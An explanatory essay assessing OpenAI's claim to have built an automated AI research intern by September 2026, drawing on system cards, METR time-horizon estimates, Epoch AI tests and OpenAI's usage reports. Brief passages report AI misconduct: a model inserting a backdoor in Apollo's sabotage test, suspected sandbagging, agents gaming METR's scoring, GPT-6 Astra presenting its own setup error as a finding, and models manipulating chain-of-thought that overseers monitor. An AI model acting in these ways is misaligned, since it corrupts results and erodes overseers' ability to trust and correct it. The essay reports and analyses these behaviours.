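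The unit-distance result gives Nguyen some support, since Sawin understood the model's construction well enough to improve it. OpenAI moved towards the medallists' position. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which accompanied the October results, called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the experts included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis.

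A result from OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, fits the medallists' fears better. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which confirmed every step. Alpöge did not release a traditional paper that a person could read.

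## Do these skills add up to doing AI research?

A computer can check 17 million lines of Lean, but no program can check whether a laboratory is working on the right problem. Pachocki cited success in coding, mathematics and physics, where answers are mostly easy to check, as evidence about research on AI, where they often aren't. He never set the argument out formally, but his answers in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* fit together roughly like this:

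1. Writing code is much of an AI researcher's daily work, and agents can now do most of it.
2. Skill at mathematical reasoning carries over to AI research.
3. Long tasks and hard-to-grade tasks are difficult for the same reason, so progress on one is progress on the other.
4. Most of what the models still lack is access to files and machines, along with more test-time compute and some extra general intelligence.

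If all four claims are true, OpenAI mostly had to put the pieces together, as Pachocki said. OpenAI and outside evaluators were already testing its models on tasks taken from AI research that winter, and the results support some of the claims much better than others.

### OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "AI self-improvement", the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. OpenAI worries that self-improvement could create new dangers faster than people could find and fix them.

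A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a high standard of security. The next level, "Critical", is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be that an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 took only about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasted for several months. OpenAI has committed to halting development at that level until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

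A mid-career engineer is more senior than an intern, so a model could fall short of the High threshold and still do an intern's work. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, called that threshold very high and expected Critical to follow soon after High.

OpenAI also does the grading itself. A group of its leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which management can accept or reject. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the company for releasing GPT-5.5 with no outside evaluators for self-improvement, the only one of the three categories without them. But OpenAI had little formal reason to avoid the High label for self-improvement that winter, because it already treated its GPT-5 models as High for biology, which requires the same security standard.

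### Results on tasks from OpenAI's own research

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, with each major release. It ruled out High self-improvement for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Four kinds of test informed these decisions:

- Code changes: the model gets OpenAI's code as it was before an employee changed it, plus a description of the change, and has to reproduce the change well enough to pass hidden tests. OpenAI called this test OpenAI PRs in December and used a similar one, Monorepo-Bench, from February.
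- MLE-Bench: the model builds and trains machine-learning systems for past contests on the website Kaggle, and succeeds if it would have won at least a bronze medal.
- PaperBench: the model has to reproduce recent AI papers from scratch, including their experiments.
- OpenAI-Proof Q&A: the model has to explain the cause of 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

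| Test | GPT-5.2 (December) | GPT-5.2-Codex (December) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | GPT-5.4 (March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Best so far | Same as GPT-5.2 | Close to both, at about 56% | Slightly higher |
| MLE-Bench | Similar to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | No score | Much better than the others |
| PaperBench | One point below the best | Best so far | No score | No score |
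| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Below the best score of 8% | 8.33% | Slightly lower | Below 8.33% |

The last row is the most revealing. According to the GPT-5.4 card, each of these problems had taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. They included unexpected drops in performance, strange training measurements and subtle bugs. The model could look through the code and the records of past runs. The best score was 8.33%, or about 1.67 of the 20 problems, so it must be an average over repeated attempts.

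The gap between 56% and 8% is relevant to Pachocki's point about coding. Suppose a model in training starts learning more slowly after a software update. Once someone traces this to a line that rounds numbers too early, changing the line is a clearly described coding task. Finding that line may require comparing old logs, forming several theories and designing a small run to tell them apart. By March, agents were fairly good at the first kind of work and very poor at the second, although both involve reading and writing code.

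OpenAI-Proof Q&A is harder than most of what a supervisor would give an intern, since its problems had held up OpenAI's own experts. A low score on it is therefore better evidence that the models aren't automated researchers than that they fall short of an intern. The models did very well on some shorter research tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model by retraining it, for example by inserting a hidden backdoor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex beat a baseline set by human machine-learning experts. These were short engineering tasks in a closed environment, with exactly specified goals.

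GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 6% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, slightly worse than its predecessor. Chance could easily explain the drop, which is roughly half a problem. Still, thezvi asked whether the model might be underperforming on purpose, and had some reason to, because Apollo had seen it do this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

Pachocki expects these skills to carry over to AI research because many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or came from other theoretical fields. That is good evidence about people, but OpenAI had no reason to hire a brilliant mathematician who couldn't run an experiment or abandon a failing idea, so the mathematicians on its staff have those skills too. A model can win an Olympiad gold medal without having been selected for them. Pachocki had also said in 2025 that developers had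 learned to make models much better at mathematics than at writing.

OpenAI's scores give a rough test of whether mathematical skill carries over to AI research. Between November 2025 and March 2026, its best result on the easier three tiers of FrontierMath rose from 31% to 50%, while its best result on OpenAI-Proof Q&A stayed at about 8% and the scores on code changes rose only a little. GPT-5.4 did improve on MLE-Bench, but it had also inherited Codex's coding skills, so the gain may not have come from better mathematics. The test is rough because the 50% came from GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of the model in the system card, and because OpenAI-Proof Q&A has only 20 very hard problems and can miss real progress. Still, if mathematical skill carried over strongly, the other scores would probably have risen more.

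Effron said that from the outside, reinforcement learning looked like a way to improve models at one thing at a time, and asked whether Pachocki agreed. Pachocki said OpenAI had found new techniques and new ways to scale them up, but he gave no measurement of how far the gains had spread.

The strongest argument that these skills carry over to AI research is that some of that research is mathematics, such as GPT-5's proof about gradient descent, so a model can help with it using mathematical skill alone. The gluon and graviton papers are evidence of the same skill, so they add little evidence about whether a model could plan an experiment or interpret disappointing results.

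### How METR measures a time horizon

An intern also has to be able to work on a task long enough to finish it. Pachocki had derived OpenAI's dates from growth in time horizons. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI agents, introduced this measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method and lists the models METR has tested.

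METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

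The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. An 80% chance means four successes for each failure, so (162/30)^*k* must equal 4, which makes *k* about 0.82. The rest of the curve follows:

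| Time a person needs | Chance that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 24 hours | 14% |

The last row extrapolates the curve beyond the reliable
 range, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. But it gives an idea of how far this model was from being able to do a job that takes three working days.

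### OpenAI's models that winter

METR's 95% range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and its range for the 80% horizon ran from 9 to 80 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure of about five hours that Pachocki gave in October was therefore roughly twice METR's estimates for the public models released before and after it, though he may have had an unreleased model in mind.

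The wide ranges come partly from a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that just 14 tasks covered the range in which most of 2025's progress occurred. Many were cybersecurity contests, and METR had published descriptions of its tasks, so a company could raise its score by training on similar ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

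On the larger set, METR estimated GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon at about 6.5 hours in February, shortly before it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its figures. It added GPT-5.4 on 10 April, the day after Pachocki's interview came out. According to Smith at gentic.news, GPT-5.4's horizon was about 5.7 hours if attempts in which it gamed the scoring count as failures, and about 13 hours if they count as successes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported that the same choice later made a large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher would have to notice a gamed result and treat it as a failure.

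Both estimates are well short of 24 hours. If GPT-5.4's success rate fell with task length as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model would finish a 24-hour task slightly less than a quarter of the time, and its 80% horizon would be about an hour. In November, METR made a deliberately aggressive projection of what OpenAI might have by April, allowing for unreleased models, and got 13 hours 25 minutes.

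### What 50% means for someone delegating a task

Suppose a task would take a researcher 5.7 hours, and GPT-5.4 has an even chance of completing it. If the attempt fails, she does the work herself. When she delegates, she therefore spends the time it takes to check the result plus, on average, half of 5.7 hours. Delegating saves her time on average if checking takes less than about 2 hours 50 minutes.

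OpenAI's deadline depended on how often agents succeeded, but an agent's value to a supervisor depends as much on how easy its failures are to spot. Even an unreliable agent can be useful if its failures are obvious. If a program crashes or Lean rejects a proof, the supervisor loses almost no time. But a failed experiment may produce a plausible table of results, and she might need to rerun half the experiment to find the error.

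Trying again helps less than the 50% success rate suggests. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With twelve such tasks, the researcher could expect about six successes from one attempt at each. With five attempts at each, she could expect at least one success on about eight tasks, because most of those with mixed results would succeed at least once. The other four would fail every time, and she wouldn't know in advance which four.

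The people METR times also start each task without any background, as a new employee or contractor would. Someone who already knows the code may finish a "six-hour" task much sooner. The horizon is therefore a fair way to compare AI with a newly arrived intern, but it makes AI look too good when compared with the researcher who would otherwise do the work.

### Are long tasks and hard-to-grade tasks the same problem?

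Pachocki argued that proving a theorem and pursuing a research direction are closely related, because in both cases the model has to judge its own progress before anyone else can. The comparison is reasonable for the middle of a project, but the two kinds of task end differently. When a model finishes a year of work on a theorem, somebody can check the proof, and the developers can train the model on the outcome. A year spent on a research direction may end with a method that works slightly better on small models, and people may still disagree about whether the direction was worth pursuing.

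METR has evidence that how a task is graded matters separately from how long it is. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. As an example, it cites agents that could solve difficult hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated its time horizons as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in real work.

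OpenAI had seen something similar while monitoring internal use of models like GPT-5.3-Codex. In the GPT-5.4 card, it cited the "limited coherence and goal sustenance" it had observed there as one reason it didn't think GPT-5.4 could carry out a long plan of its own to sabotage research. An intern on a three-day task also needs to be able to hold on to a goal. OpenAI wrote that assessment in early March, around the time Pachocki told Effron that models able to work alone for a couple of days were not very far off.

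### Would better access supply the rest?

The models fell short in several of these tests despite having good access to information or compute. OpenAI-Proof Q&A gave them the code and records they needed to investigate each problem. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, but going beyond 5 million helped only modestly. More test-time compute would not have enabled that model to do three-day tasks.

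But Pachocki wanted AI systems to look beyond files, reading Slack as employees do and learning from the context there. A researcher looking into a strange result may remember that a colleague mentioned a faulty machine last week, and tests of this kind don't include that sort of memory. The scaffold also made a large difference. In METR's preliminary comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour in the Codex harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for other ways of working. Better engineering could therefore bring gains, as Pachocki claimed, but they don't seem large enough to explain the gap by themselves.

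### Karpathy's experiment

AutoResearch, the project that Effron brought up, did put an agent in charge of a whole series of experiments. Karpathy gave the agent a single file of code that trains a small language model, along with instructions in plain English. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the result is better than before, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour this way, or roughly 100 overnight.

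In March 2026 Karpathy reported leaving an agent to work for about two days on nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and was mildly surprised that the agent found so much.

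This is modest but real AI research, and the agent needed no help between experiments. It succeeded under favorable conditions, since a person had chosen the goal and reduced it to one number, and the agent could test each idea within minutes. The time limit also favors changes that help early in training, so an agent working this way could discard a method that only improves results after a week.

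Trying so many changes also risks false discoveries. If 1% of useless edits looked like improvements by luck, 700 attempts would produce about seven. Karpathy's test on the larger model was a sensible precaution, and he decided to do it himself.

### The cost of experiments

Running 700 five-minute experiments on one GPU takes about 58 GPU-hours. If each experiment instead required 1,000 GPUs for a day, the same search would take 16.8 million GPU-hours. Models working on a proof can try hundreds of approaches using only the compute needed for their own reasoning. In AI research, testing an idea can take far more compute than coming up with it, so a laboratory that gets a thousand new suggestions a day still has to decide which few to run.

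Small experiments can substitute for large ones only if their results hold up at larger scale. Pachocki described this problem when Effron asked how he divides OpenAI's computing power. He reserves a large part of it for the methods he thinks matter most for general intelligence, even though spreading it more widely would speed up many smaller projects. Before prioritizing a method, he asks whether OpenAI understands it, whether it will work at larger scale, and whether later research can build on it.

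Answering these questions takes a different skill from the ones OpenAI's models had demonstrated. People chose the First Proof problems, the physics calculations and Karpathy's goal. When Brian Spears let GPT-5 look for good settings in his fusion simulations, he found it was bad at design. None of the four kinds of test in OpenAI's system cards requires a model to choose what to study.

An intern doesn't need that skill, because under Pachocki's definition someone else supplies the idea. The objection is much stronger against the researcher he promised for March 2028. For the September 2026 target, the weaker part of his case was task length. The evidence from that winter supports giving an agent a clearly described task that would take a person about an hour and produce an easily checked result, but OpenAI wanted to delegate tasks of a few days.

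## Did OpenAI reach research-intern level by September 2026?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its research-intern goal, "according to our measurements". Its figures reasonably support that claim for tasks that would take a person a few hours, as long as someone guides the work. But OpenAI's definition of an intern also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and the company doesn't appear to have published a success rate for those.

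OpenAI made the announcement in a longer report, *Research acceleration*, which described how its researchers used coding agents. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.) Most of the figures show how much people used the agents, and only a few show how often the agents succeeded.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

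OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and divided it into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

The ratio works out to 24.8 hours of agent time per researcher per working day. One agent running around the clock would nearly reach that, and four running at once would take a little over six hours. OpenAI said a growing share of its researchers ran at least four agents at once, including subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job.

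Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the figure in Fortune as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. OpenAI hadn't said that; its figure measured how long agents ran, which can greatly overstate or understate how much they produced. An agent that spends 24 hours failing to find a bug adds three agent-workdays and no output. An agent that takes one hour to do a person's full day of work adds a full day of output but only an eighth of an agent-workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, also warned against concluding that OpenAI's research had become three times faster.

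More output can also require more checking. On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

A survey in OpenAI's November update gives a better idea of how valuable the agents were to their users. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. This is a rough guess because the question was hypothetical, but it is well below the ratio for running time, which had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October.

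### Spending, experiments and planning

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use used more than $600 of inference compute a day. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so a minority of heavy users probably accounted for much of the total. These figures are based on the prices outside customers would pay, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different.

Median daily spending had been about $150 in early July, judging by the chart Willison (2026) reproduced. He guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October the median was $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a 250-day working year, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Median spending had roughly quadrupled since August, while average running time had not quite doubled. An hour of agent work may have become more expensive. EconoTimes'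 *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI listed a shift to costlier models among the possible reasons.

Experiment counts measure research more directly than dollar amounts do. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but also that its computing power had grown significantly over the same period. People with more GPUs would run more experiments even if they wrote all the code by hand, and the report doesn't separate the two effects.

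OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

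The planning figure is a share of tokens, so it could understate how much of the planning agents did. A decision to drop one experiment and start another might take 500 tokens to explain, and the code for the new experiment 50,000. An agent that made every such decision would still spend only about 1% of its tokens on planning. But OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, so the small share probably does reflect that people were in charge.

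Some of the most convincing evidence that agents were useful is also the least precise. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Fixing a broken experiment is a good example of an intern's job. Attendance at the office hours fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those questions had gone instead. People who are stuck have a strong reason to go wherever they'll get a working answer, and more of them were apparently getting it from an agent.

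### How often the agents succeeded

OpenAI used an AI "agentic classifier" to review tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July and judge whether each had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and reported that success rates had generally risen in several of the groups.

The method has an advantage over a benchmark because it uses tasks that researchers actually wanted done. But OpenAI left out any task whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly worked, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier could also miss the same mistakes as the agents it was grading. If an agent broke an evaluation's scoring code and the researcher didn't notice, the record of the session would look like a success.

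The longest tasks that OpenAI discussed in September would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention. An intern can need help, since the definition includes "under human direction". The time spent helping matters more, but a one-line correction and an afternoon of debugging each count as one intervention.

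On 18 November, OpenAI gave firmer numbers in its next report, *The jagged frontier*, which estimated how often agents finished a task without human intervention. The last row of the table below, which is not from OpenAI, extends the trend to a job of three working days.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
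| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 24 hours (extrapolated) | about 4% | about 18% |

The extrapolation assumes, as METR's curve for time horizons does, that the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. It treats the two groups as tasks of about three and six hours. In October, the odds were 46:54 (0.85) for the shorter tasks and 35:65 (0.54) for the longer ones, a drop by a factor of 0.63. Two more doublings, from six hours to 24, would reduce the odds to 0.54 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.21, which is a chance of roughly 18%. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and researchers may choose their longest tasks differently from their short ones. The success rate would be higher, perhaps much higher, if a person stepped in when needed.

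Even so, when Pachocki recorded his interview, OpenAI's agents were finishing only about one in eight of the tasks that take a person most of a working day (March column). By October they were finishing more than one in three. Better agents may not explain all of that gain, because OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned.

Such a change could have a large effect, because success depended heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a researcher's tasks were split evenly between the two kinds, agents would succeed on 52% of them. If she learned from experience and raised the share of monitoring tasks to three-quarters, the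 rate would rise to about 65% with no improvement in the agents.

Watching a run is probably easier because signs of trouble, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the error rate, appear in the measurements. Inference code must be correct and run fast on particular chips, and a change that improves one can harm the other. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, reported the 25% as a 75% failure rate for agents on complex inference code. That overstates the failure rate, since the 75% includes any task that an agent completed after a person stepped in.

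OpenAI also interviewed staff for the November report. They complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released three days before announcing the intern, they credited those ideas to people. They said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This would be more than an intern contributes, and more than the "minor" ideas Pachocki described in the spring. As in the spring, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how good the ideas were or how much of the work Codex did.

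### Can a company grade its own intern?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) correctly complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI also published the definition on the same day as the result, so nobody could have used it to test the company's systems beforehand. But the definition matches what Pachocki had said in March and April, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have lowered its standard at the last minute.

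OpenAI was also more candid in the report than it needed to be to make its case. It volunteered the figure for interventions and the tiny share of planning. It wrote that lines of code and numbers of experiments are easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with them. In an appendix on methods, it acknowledged that the data miss some of the agents' use. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to publish such measurements. Outsiders still can't see the underlying records, so they can follow how OpenAI calculated its figures but can't check them.

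Gear Live thought the numbers were probably accurate, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. But they cover tasks of up to eight hours, so they can't establish a claim about tasks of a few days. The definition says only that the system "can" carry out such tasks, without specifying how often it must succeed. A system that succeeds with 18% of them can do so in one sense, but a researcher who gave it six would have to rescue or redo about five. OpenAI could have settled much of this by naming a success rate in advance and letting outsiders choose and grade the tasks, as the First Proof organizers did in their second round.

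### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The closest thing to such a test came from Epoch AI, which tried models on its own staff's regular tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes these tasks, which include planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Epoch graded the results against lists of requirements based on the standards it applies to employees. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

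This doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task if a person had handed it in. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

GPT-6 Astra made one mistake of the kind a supervisor has to worry about. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A model that gets 60% of problems right with enough tokens would score about 47% if 22% of its answers were missing and counted as wrong, and a reader of the final table would have no reason to suspect the setup.

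Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with any success rate from an AI classifier.

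Employees are held to a higher standard than interns, and most interns have their work sent back. Epoch also tested publicly available models, without OpenAI's internal tools or colleagues who know how to get the best out of them. The results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, though they suggest that its intern needs close supervision when a task calls for judgment. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is what OpenAI's definition covers. Epoch had dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

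### Is AI research getting faster?

Gear Live proposed watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than it used to. This is a harder test than the intern goal, because a laboratory with excellent AI interns could still lack computing power or good ideas. But OpenAI wanted the interns to "meaningfully accelerate" its researchers, and two other laboratories have produced evidence on whether such systems do.

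In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

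In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since October, or he may have meant that the models' help was important but had not raised the overall pace. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it came with measurements, and because a company has less reason to boast in a safety report than in an interview about its products.

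Anthropic's results point the other way. METR examined the company's progress in October and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, METR is independent of Anthropic, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable from an outside group. METR's figure is close to the 1.7 implied by OpenAI's survey, but the two measure different things and the similarity may be a coincidence.

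### Pachocki's call for caution

On the day OpenAI declared the goal met, its chief scientist argued in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should be prepared to slow down. Pachocki strongly expected that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He said OpenAI was steering its research that way and had chosen not to put extra effort into improving its models at research mathematics. But he thought no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's main safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and he reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common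 until there were shared safety standards, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. Kahn called part of this argument circular, because Pachocki also wrote that the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. Companies could have good reason both to slow down and to build such defenses, but the essay gives no rule for deciding when the defense is worth the added danger.

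OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks after a security incident in July that involved its own agents. In August it restricted work on Astra again, over the model's hacking abilities. Within a week, researchers' use of computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Their use on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop because those models had a larger share to begin with. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* called this the most useful thing in either of OpenAI's posts. Restricting one model may do little to slow a laboratory if its researchers and their agents can move to another within a week.
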